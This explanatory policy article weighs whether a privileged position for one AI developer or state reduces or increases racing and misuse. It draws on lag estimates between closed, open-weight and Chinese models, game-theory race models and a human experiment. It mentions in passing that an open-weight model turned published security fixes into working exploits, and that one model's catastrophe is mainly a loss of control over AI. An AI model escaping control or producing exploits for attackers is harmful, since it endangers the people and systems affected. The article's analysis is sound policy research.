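# Whether privileged positions for one AI developer or state reduce or increase racing and misuse

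## What a privileged position is and why its effect is disputed

In AI policy, a privileged position is a lasting advantage in access, inputs, legal status or mandate that one developer or state (or a small named group) receives and others do not. The party that has it is the holder, and a developer or state without it is an excluded party. Privileged positions come up in arguments about chip exports, who may use the most dangerous models, and whether a country should build advanced AI in a single project. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether privileged positions help. Some expect them to calm the competition between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, while others expect them to cause more haste and abuse.

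Privileged positions differ in who grants them, who holds them, what they give the holder and whether the grantor can take them back.

| What it gives | Example | Grantor and holder | Can the grantor withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early or exclusive access to a model | Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model for cyber defence | A company grants it; chosen users hold it | Yes, as long as the model stays on the company's own systems |
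| Protected supply of chips | US export controls on advanced AI chips | A state grants it; developers on its side hold it | In part: the state can lift the controls, but the head start remains |
| Official status | A White House review of certain closed models | A government grants it; developers whose models qualify hold it | Yes, by a change of policy |
| Sole mandate to build | Proposals for one national AI project | A state grants it; one organisation holds it | In law yes, though no rival may be left to take over |

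A privilege is easiest to withdraw when it depends on computers that the grantor controls. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). When a model is closed, meaning users can reach it only through the developer's own service, the developer can monitor use, repair safeguards, choose its users and withdraw the model. The developer permanently loses these abilities once it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Access to chips is an intermediate case. In January 2026 the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on careers and AI risk. The approval weakened American developers' privilege but did not undo what they had already built with it.

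The example of official status is weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly does not cover open models so far. A review gives a model official recognition, but it also burdens the developer. It becomes a privilege only if customers or government agencies start to treat the reviewed models as the approved ones.

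A lead is how far one party is ahead of the next, in capability or in months. It differs from a privileged position because a company can build a lead with talent and money, without being granted any privilege. People confuse the two because most grants are meant to create or protect a lead. But a grant can fail to produce a lead, or remain in force after the lead has disappeared.

### Racing, safety investment and misuse

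Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less caution, than one would if no rival were close. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a developer would have acted without close rivals. A company that develops AI quickly is not necessarily racing. It may be moving fast only because the product is so profitable, in which case removing its rivals would not slow it down.

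Safety investment is the money, computing power and time that a developer spends on making a system less dangerous instead of more capable. Safety investment alone does not show how much a developer is racing, because a developer could double its safety budget and still release a model two months too early in response to a competitor's announcement.

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of an AI system, whether by outsiders or by the holder of a privileged position. An outsider might download a model, or trick a company's service, and use it to break into a hospital's network. A holder might use a model that nobody else has against political opponents or commercial rivals. Keeping a dangerous model in few hands plausibly reduces misuse by outsiders, but it could increase misuse by the holder, because the people who might have resisted lack an equal tool. Counting only misuse by outsiders therefore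 makes almost every restriction look good.

### The case for a secure leader and the case against

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a version of the favourable case in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pacing is his word for deliberately slowing the most advanced development. He argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed would overtake them. In a passage that Qian quotes in the newsletter ChinaTalk, he argues that democracies should keep the widest lead they can, since it gives them the "breathing room" to slow down.

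On this view, if being first is worth a lot, a developer that could lose first place next week has a reason to skip any test that takes a month. With a year's lead, the same developer can run the test, fix what it finds and still be in front. A privileged position also limits misuse, because fewer parties can run a dangerous model, and the developer can watch them and cut them off. A policy of keeping all developers level would therefore produce the worst combination, with every developer in a hurry and many parties able to run dangerous systems.

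Opponents argue that excluded parties have no particular reason to believe the holder of a privileged position will use its lead to be cautious, since the holder could just as well use that lead to pull further ahead. So excluded parties work faster, accept more risk or try to steal what they cannot buy. The prospect of a privileged position can also start a race before anyone holds one. Once a government shows that it will favour one company, each candidate has a reason to compete for that favour, perhaps by showing off a capability it would otherwise have tested for longer. After one company wins, nobody is well placed to check it, because customers have no other supplier and outside researchers cannot test a model they cannot use.

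These two accounts are partly compatible. The holder might slow down while the excluded parties speed up, and whether the overall effect is good or bad then depends on which of them is closer to building something dangerous. The accounts conflict more directly over what a leader should do with its lead. Amodei wants the leader to use its lead to slow down, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, regards the US lead as too small for that. Sacks described the US as "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded, as 80,000 Hours reports, that every month counts.

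Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, points to this weakness. People in Washington said that stricter export controls would make the US comfortable with pacing, but when asked how far ahead would be far enough, none of them had a clear answer. Qian infers that their answer in practice is "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. This is a good objection, because a holder that keeps raising the lead it needs to feel secure will never slow down. It shows that the favourable case needs a threshold, stated in advance, at which the holder starts to slow, though it does not show that leads are useless.

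### How long a lead lasts

Both sides of the dispute need to know how long the lead is. For the holder, the lead is roughly how long it can delay without being overtaken. For anyone worried about outsiders, it is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download for free.

Researchers usually express a lead as a lag in months. They take the follower's best model, find when the leader had one about as good, and count the months in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar scale. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is cited below as CAISI (2026). AISI compares models on cyber tasks.

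| Who trails whom | Lag | Period or model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind US, general ability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
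| Chinese behind US, general ability | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI |

The four-month lag in the first row comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI's researchers resampled their benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If they require the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag becomes six months. The average gap over the period measured was 8 index points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a cruder calculation gives a lag of about seven months.

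The actual lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models by third parties may exaggerate the difference. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which CAISI fixed in advance and which includes unpublished tests.

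The rows for China and for open-weight models overlap considerably, since the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Later estimates of the Chinese lag agree with the table. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. These estimates may rest on some of the same benchmark data, so they support the table less strongly than they appear to.

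Headlines about America's AI lead have changed much more than the measurements of it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to a ranking in which K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records that K3 came third on a broader index. When British and American testers measured its cyber abilities, K3 reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Given 41 known software flaws to exploit, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while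 the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. The American lead had more or less vanished in front-end coding but was large in cyber abilities, which matter more for misuse.

Later reports disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That percentage can't be converted into months, because a small difference in score can hide a long delay on a test that most models nearly pass. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a much wider gap that autumn on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the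 US closes loopholes in chip rental and American developers resist copying. Because the nine-month figure is a projection, Epoch's October cyber figure remains firmer.

It is also unclear whether the lag on cyber tasks is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, but it warned against extrapolating from this to the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how dangerous the follower already is. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trails by six to seven months, had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet distributed into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

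The lead between American companies is even shorter. In Epoch AI's data to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, against 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 155.1 for Meta's Muse Spark. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's lead is two to four months, and the margins of error overlap. This complicates the favourable case, because export controls may protect the American lead, but no American company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. The companies would have to slow down together to use the national lead for caution.

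The lag also depends on what the holder releases, because Chinese developers learn from American models as they appear. They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. ChinaTalk estimates that without this and other ways of following closely behind, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. 80,000 Hours cites a similar figure, about 13 months, for the lag expected from China's computing power alone. If those estimates are about right, a holder that delays a release also delays what its followers can copy. An extra six months of testing would then shorten its lead by much less than six months, so Amodei's budget for caution would be larger than the measured gap suggests.

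## How a larger lead changes the safety choices of leader and follower

The case for privileged positions depends on the leader becoming more careful as its lead grows. Researchers have studied this mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and their models give different results. In one, a larger lead always lets the leader take more care, as long as the follower does not become more averse to losing. In another, a follower that is behind but still capable becomes reckless, and the leader may then rush too.

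### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

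Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it, because that is now the chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it gains from cutting corners only when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as D/e without tempting the second team to overtake it, and it never needs to go above 1:

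s = min(1, D/e)

This matches the result in the paper. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, which would make winning worth 0.3. Accepting defeat is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the team has no reason to try to win.

Suppose a government gives the leader a privileged position that widens the gap to 0.4. If e stays at 0.5, safety rises to 0.8. But if exclusion makes the second team mind losing much more, so that e rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. The chance of disaster then rises from 40% to 50%, even though the lead has grown by a third. At this new level of enmity, the leader would need a gap of 0.48 to be as careful as it was before.

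Armstrong and colleagues keep enmity, e, fixed and equal for all teams, so a grant that changes e goes beyond their model. The extension is small because only the second team's e appears in the derivation, so how much the leader dislikes the follower makes no difference. The excluded party's e depends on what it expects to happen to it if the holder wins, and will be close to 1 if it expects the holder to use AI to ruin it. A grant could also come with terms that reduce e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) derives the same formula for the leader's safety and shows that a promise to give away part of the winnings effectively lowers e.

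In principle, the formula also shows how far ahead is far enough, which Qian's contacts in Washington could not say. Once D equals e, the leader takes every precaution and a larger lead adds nothing. But nobody knows e, and D is not measured in months. A D of 1 is the whole advantage that a team gets from dropping all its precautions. If those precautions take a year, a six-month lead is a D of 0.5. If they take three months, the same lead is enough for full safety at any e up to 1, so making precautions faster has the same effect as lengthening the lead.

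It also matters which rival is second. In May 2026, OpenAI led its nearest American competitor by about two months. If precautions take a year, that is a gap of about 0.2, which at e = 0.5 supports a safety level of only 0.4. Protecting American companies from Chinese ones would not change this number. On this model, a state that picks a national champion from behind the leader would do more harm than one that picks nobody. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and a government grant adds 0.2 to the second team's capability, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and safety falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

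### Who knows how large the lead is

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams know less about one another. They assume each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table uses their formulas with that maximum set at 1, so the largest possible capability gap equals the gain from dropping all precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
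|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that knows it is in a close race also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the outcome. Public knowledge of everyone's capability can be better or worse than private knowledge, depending on the rest of the situation. At low enmity, it can reduce the risk because some leaders discover that they are far enough ahead not to need to cut safety.

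Going from two teams to five increases the risk in all six comparisons the table allows. There is an exception when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps, which is a point in favour of privileged positions that leave fewer serious competitors.

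Secrecy looks less useful as a policy than the first column suggests. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. Secrecy is also largely unavailable in 2026, because research organisations publish estimates of the gap every few months. The last column is closer to current conditions, and in it the size of the lead determines how careful the leader is.

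The weakest part of the model is its treatment of the follower. It assumes the leader always wins, so the follower's recklessness never hurts anyone and matters only as a threat that keeps the leader's safety low. That assumption would be reasonable if the better team were certain to finish first. But technology races involve more luck than that, and a follower with some chance of winning might take that chance.

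### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race that the follower can win. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology that would give the first successful user a decisive military or political advantage. Each state is at knowledge level 1, 2 or 3 and has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, both states see their knowledge levels, and each decides whether to deploy the technology now or wait until it understands it better.

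A state can deploy any version up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but the closer a version is to the limit of the state's knowledge, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives each side −1. Since e is below 1, both sides would rather lose than have a disaster.

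Stafford and colleagues mainly compare a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the follower at level 1, to a tie, with both at level 2. They find that the gap is more dangerous if enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. Otherwise the tie is more dangerous, except at very low enmity, when both states wait for mastery and neither situation has any risk.

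In one of the paper's examples, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge has an 11% chance of disaster, while staying one level below has a 1% chance. Suppose that the follower's level 1 technology also has a 3% chance of winning, and that the follower will certainly lose if it waits. With e = 0.9, losing gives it a payoff of −0.9, so a disaster would lower its payoff by only another 0.1. The 11% risk therefore lowers its expected payoff by 0.011, while the 3% chance of avoiding defeat raises it by 0.027, so the follower deploys. With e = 0.7, the same risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.033 and the chance of winning raises it by 0.021, so the follower waits.

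If this follower catches up to level 2, it can deploy something equally powerful with only a 1% risk of disaster. It wants to win as much as before, but it is safer because it no longer has to work at the limit of its knowledge. Helping a follower catch up can therefore reduce the danger. This is impossible in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where well-informed teams that are tied take no safety precautions.

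A leader that expects a reckless follower has a reason to deploy early instead of using its lead to be careful, because this ends the race before the follower causes a disaster. In the example with the 11% risk, the leader deploys before mastery whenever the follower does, sometimes at the limit of its own knowledge. A leader is more willing to wait if it expects the follower to be cautious after catching up. So the "breathing room" that Amodei wants from a lead depends partly on how the leader expects the excluded party to behave.

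Risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that it gives up, because cutting corners would give it little chance of winning. As it starts to catch up, it becomes more reckless, and when enmity is high it becomes more cautious again only once it is nearly level with the leader. A policy that widens the lead would therefore raise or lower risk depending on how large the lead becomes. Export controls that push a level competitor slightly behind could create the frustrated, capable follower that Stafford and colleagues worry about, while controls that leave it too far behind to compete would reduce the risk.

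The leads of 2026 look too short to put anyone out of contention. Chinese developers lag by six or seven months, so their models would have been the best in the world earlier the same year. Such models may not be able to win anything decisive, though. If only the newest model can, the follower's older technology is useless for this purpose and a gap is calming. But a state half a year behind can still do harm through cyber attacks, since an open-weight model can already turn published security fixes into working exploits. The dangerous middle case therefore seems more plausible for cyber operations than for a race to some transformative system, though no one has measured the enmity or the chances of success.

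Stafford and colleagues try several changes to the model. If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has a reason to rush to prevent the follower's mistakes, but the comparison between gaps and ties does not change. If even the third level of knowledge is dangerous, larger gaps become possible. A large gap is then worse than a small one when enmity is high and the follower is capable, and it is the safest situation when either enmity or the follower's capability is low.

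With three states, a single leader is safest when enmity is low or the followers are weak, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity and the followers' capability are both high. Between these conditions, two leaders and one follower can be safest. For privileges that go to a small named group, this suggests that admitting a second member can be safer than limiting access to one member or opening it to everyone.

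In the same model, safety research can increase the overall danger. In an example with e = 0.3, both states hold back from the most dangerous deployments if deploying at the limit has a 21% chance of disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy at the limit at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Further safety improvements reduce it again. A holder that spends its lead on safety research and shares modest results with excluded parties could therefore encourage them to deploy something they had considered too dangerous. The effect is weaker when enmity is high, because the states are often already deploying their most powerful versions.

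Stafford and colleagues caution against turning their results into a general policy of widening or narrowing gaps. They count only the least dangerous equilibrium in each situation, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse. Lower enmity never increases the risk in their model or in that of Armstrong and colleagues. In both models, therefore, antagonising the party excluded from a grant can raise the risk and never lowers it. The models differ on how the extra lead itself affects the risk. Neither model lets a party choose how hard to work, so both cover racing by taking less care but not racing by developing AI faster.

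### Developers who copy what works

In both models, every party calculates its best choice correctly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Developers race in pairs over many rounds, with small earnings in each round and a large prize at the end. A developer that ignores safety moves faster and saves money, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains.

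In a short race, the final prize is nearly all that matters. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, a population of unsafe developers collects prizes 1.5 times as quickly, but each developer keeps its gains only if it avoids a setback. Everyone would therefore do better by being safe if the risk of a setback exceeds a third. Yet unsafe behaviour spreads at any risk below 78%, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers that copy one another end up worse off than if everyone were safe.

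In long races, by contrast, the prize is so distant that developers depend on their earnings from each round, and caution can spread even where Han and colleagues calculate that taking risks would make developers better off. Their calculation includes only the developers' own gains, so it doesn't show that the public would benefit too. The developers in their model also start level, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a granted lead. It does show that the prize affects safety choices. A privileged position that offered one enormous reward soon would make a race more like a short one, in which unsafe behaviour spreads easily.

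*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers who can differ in their number of connections, but not in how far ahead they are. Each developer races against its neighbours in a network and may copy them. When all developers have the same number of neighbours, the results hardly differ from those of Han and colleagues. When a few developers have very many neighbours, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in short races, and the well-connected developers are more inclined to be safe.

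The researchers then made some of the best-connected developers always act safely, whatever the others did. In short races where safety was better for everyone, this led much of the population to act safely too. In long races, one such developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone act safely, even when taking some risk would have been beneficial.

This gives the favourable case a different argument, that the holder spreads caution by example, whatever the size of its lead. The argument works only if others can see what the holder does and want to copy it, and many privileged positions would not meet that condition. Well-connected developers also lost nearly all their influence when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, so their influence had depended on higher total earnings. Others would be unlikely to copy a holder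 that worked in secret or lost its commercial success through caution.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants were recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize worth £2.

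A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all their own earnings from the race. Playing unsafe in only half the rounds halved that chance.

Neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses held. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the share of unsafe moves was almost the same (56.4% and 55.8%). They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

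The share of unsafe moves was higher in the 10% group, at 64.0%. This is weak evidence that people responded to the risk, because the researchers added that group later and its participants came from a different mix of countries. The difference was no longer significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics. At a risk of 10%, two players who always play unsafe earn slightly more on average than two who always play safe, so unsafe play in that group was not necessarily a collective failure.

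The more interesting results are exploratory, because the researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. People were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the most detailed regression, for someone who was about level and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This association appears in all the main regressions that include the rival's last move, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance (p = 0.057).

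The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Four of the main regressions include the players' positions, and only one finds a significant effect of being ahead. In that regression, when both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048). After a participant's own unsafe move, being further ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play. The two simpler regressions, which do not separate these situations, also show more unsafe play by those ahead, but not significantly. Winners played unsafe more often than losers overall, which is unsurprising because unsafe moves are faster in this game.

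The game's rules may also have produced part of the pattern. Only winners and players who tied could suffer the setback, so anyone who expected to lose could play unsafe and collect the higher payments without risking it. A player comfortably ahead had the opposite incentive, since a few safe moves reduced the risk without giving up the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, at a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the four simple strategies they considered is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against someone who always plays unsafe, this keeps a player half a step behind for the whole game, and so safe from the setback. Coming second would not protect an excluded state in the same way, because a serious AI disaster would harm it too.

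With a £2 prize and a two-minute limit on each decision, the experiment is also weak evidence of how large a risk a government or frontier developer would accept. Companies have boards, safety staff and regulators, who might restrain a reckless reaction or demand one when a rival pulls ahead. The experiment can show that people who don't enjoy risk may still tend to match a rival's unsafe conduct. This makes it more plausible that similar pressure affects the people who run AI companies and governments, but the experiment does not measure how strong that pressure is.

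The researchers also didn't give either player a privileged position. Both started level, and a player could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the other, so the results mix the effect of having a lead with the character of the player who took it. A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start, make a disaster cost both players their money, and compare these pairs with pairs that started level. If the researchers also varied how much the loser stood to lose, they could test whether exclusion cancels the benefit of a lead, as it does in the example where the gap grows to 0.4 and safety falls to 0.5.

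## How the number of competitors changes the speed of development

A privileged position could also remove the holder's rivals. A state might give one organisation the sole mandate to build advanced AI, or cut off everyone else's supply of chips. With nobody left to overtake it, the holder could go as slowly as it liked. How much it would slow down depends on how much of its speed came from competition, and on whether all its rivals are really gone. In several economic models from 2026, competing firms can end up taking more risk than they would choose together, but the models differ on how much having fewer competitors would help.

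### How far two firms go

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed and choose only when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits, and the danger per step never falls as the technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

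One more small step raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but carries some chance of losing them all. A firm therefore continues as long as the percentage gain is larger than the chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh show that the race always ends between two points. The lower point is where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper point is where two level firms would stop if each believed the other was about to stop.

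An invented example shows how far apart these points can be. Suppose the firms divide a fixed pool of profits, and a firm at technology level x whose rival is at level y gets this share:

share = e^(0.2x) / (e^(0.2x) + e^(0.2y))

In this formula, known as a logit, only the difference between the two levels matters. Firms at the same level get half each, and a firm one step ahead gets 55%. Suppose also that the disaster rate at level t is 0.01t per step, so it is 5% at level 5 and 10% at level 10.

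When both firms are at the same level, advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 10% per step. The disaster rate reaches 10% at level 10, which is the upper bound on where the race ends. If the rival is still at level 0, the gain is 0.2 / (e^(0.2t) + 1), where t is the leader's level. This gain shrinks as the lead grows because the leader has fewer customers left to win. The disaster rate equals the gain at about level 5.2, which is the lower bound. The total chance of a disaster is 13% if the race ends at level 5.2 and 39% if it ends at level 10.

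The race stops by level 10 because each firm can see what the other does. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will then find the next step too dangerous as well, so it doesn't have to fear that the rival will carry on alone. The firms either stop together at level 10 or at different times below it.

Fudenberg and Koh call the lower bound a monopolist's stopping point, but it does not quite describe a firm without rivals. In the example, the firm stuck at level 0 still has 26% of the profits when the leader reaches 5.2. A firm with no rival would already have all the profits, so it would gain nothing by advancing and would stop immediately. That result is extreme because total profits are fixed. If each step also made a firm's market worth 5% more, a sole firm would go to level 5, while two firms could go as far as level 15. Removing all rivals would then greatly reduce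 the danger, but the sole firm would still accept a 12% chance of disaster to increase its own profits.

The upper bound also applies to races with more than two firms. With the fixed pool, it rises from level 10 for two firms to 13.3 for three and 16 for five, and the chance of disaster at the upper bound rises from 39% to 59% and 72%. The bound never exceeds level 20 with any number of firms. The first rival therefore accounts for half of the maximum effect, and a privilege that reduces five competitors to two would lower the bound less than one that reduces two to one.

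### What the firms know about each other

The upper bound depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops then falls behind while its rival continues, and the rival's work can still cause a disaster. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs, though they could also coordinate on stopping. With shorter delays they do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go past the upper bound. Under some further conditions, the largest expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

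Even poor monitoring is sometimes enough to end a race. In one of the paper's examples, continued racing would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average, yet the firms can race forever only if the average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped is longer than 15 units. A safe joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as continuing to race, so a firm gains by stopping even if its rival will probably not notice in time.

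Distrust is harder to overcome. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, whatever it saw, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. In the same example, though, the suspicion has to be extreme. If news travelled instantly, the firms could avoid this outcome as long as each saw at least a 5% chance that its rival was willing to stop.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also keep firms from stopping. Suppose each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three units of time on average, both firms can stop at the start. If it takes one unit, each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop, because it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so neither stops. If news takes less than about half a unit, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will quickly follow.

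A developer or state with no competitors does not need to monitor or trust a rival. But if a privileged position leaves one serious competitor, it could make the race harder to stop, particularly if the holder moves its work into a secret government programme, because the rival would then find it harder to tell whether the holder had slowed down.

These results also assume that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, a firm cannot escape the risk by stopping, so it considers only the risk that the next step adds. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher level of danger can then prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose.

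Real developers can also slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than that maximum. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's technology exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and existing systems remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

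At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and even without government intervention the firms can keep the technology within what safety knowledge can handle. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are possible, so the firms' expectations of each other matter. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms make restraint easier to sustain. But if the danger is mild enough, firms may still race even when safety progresses nearly as fast as development.

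In the restrained equilibrium, a leading firm eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower goes at full speed. This resembles the careful leader that supporters of privileged positions hope for. The follower's haste is harmless in this model because only the most advanced technology can cause a disaster. That assumption excludes the kind of reckless follower found in Stafford and colleagues' model.

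Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the informal truce can then build a lead before its rival can respond, and a longer delay allows a larger lead.

### Three labs and a common rule

None of these results is expressed in months. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a "takeoff period" would last with and without competition. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, each frontier lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for research that improves capability. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab,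 by which Gan means mainly a loss of control over AI, ruins all of them.

Slower development reduces the danger because it leaves more time for safety research. In Gan's main calculation, each year of that research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends more months running systems that are already dangerous.

With three competing labs, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan compares this with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, set to maximise the labs' combined value, under which the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. The table also shows the results when only one of the two causes of racing is present. Its second column shows how much a one-month delay by all labs must reduce the total hazard for the delay to be worthwhile to a lab or under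 the common rule.

| Situation | Required reduction in hazard | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

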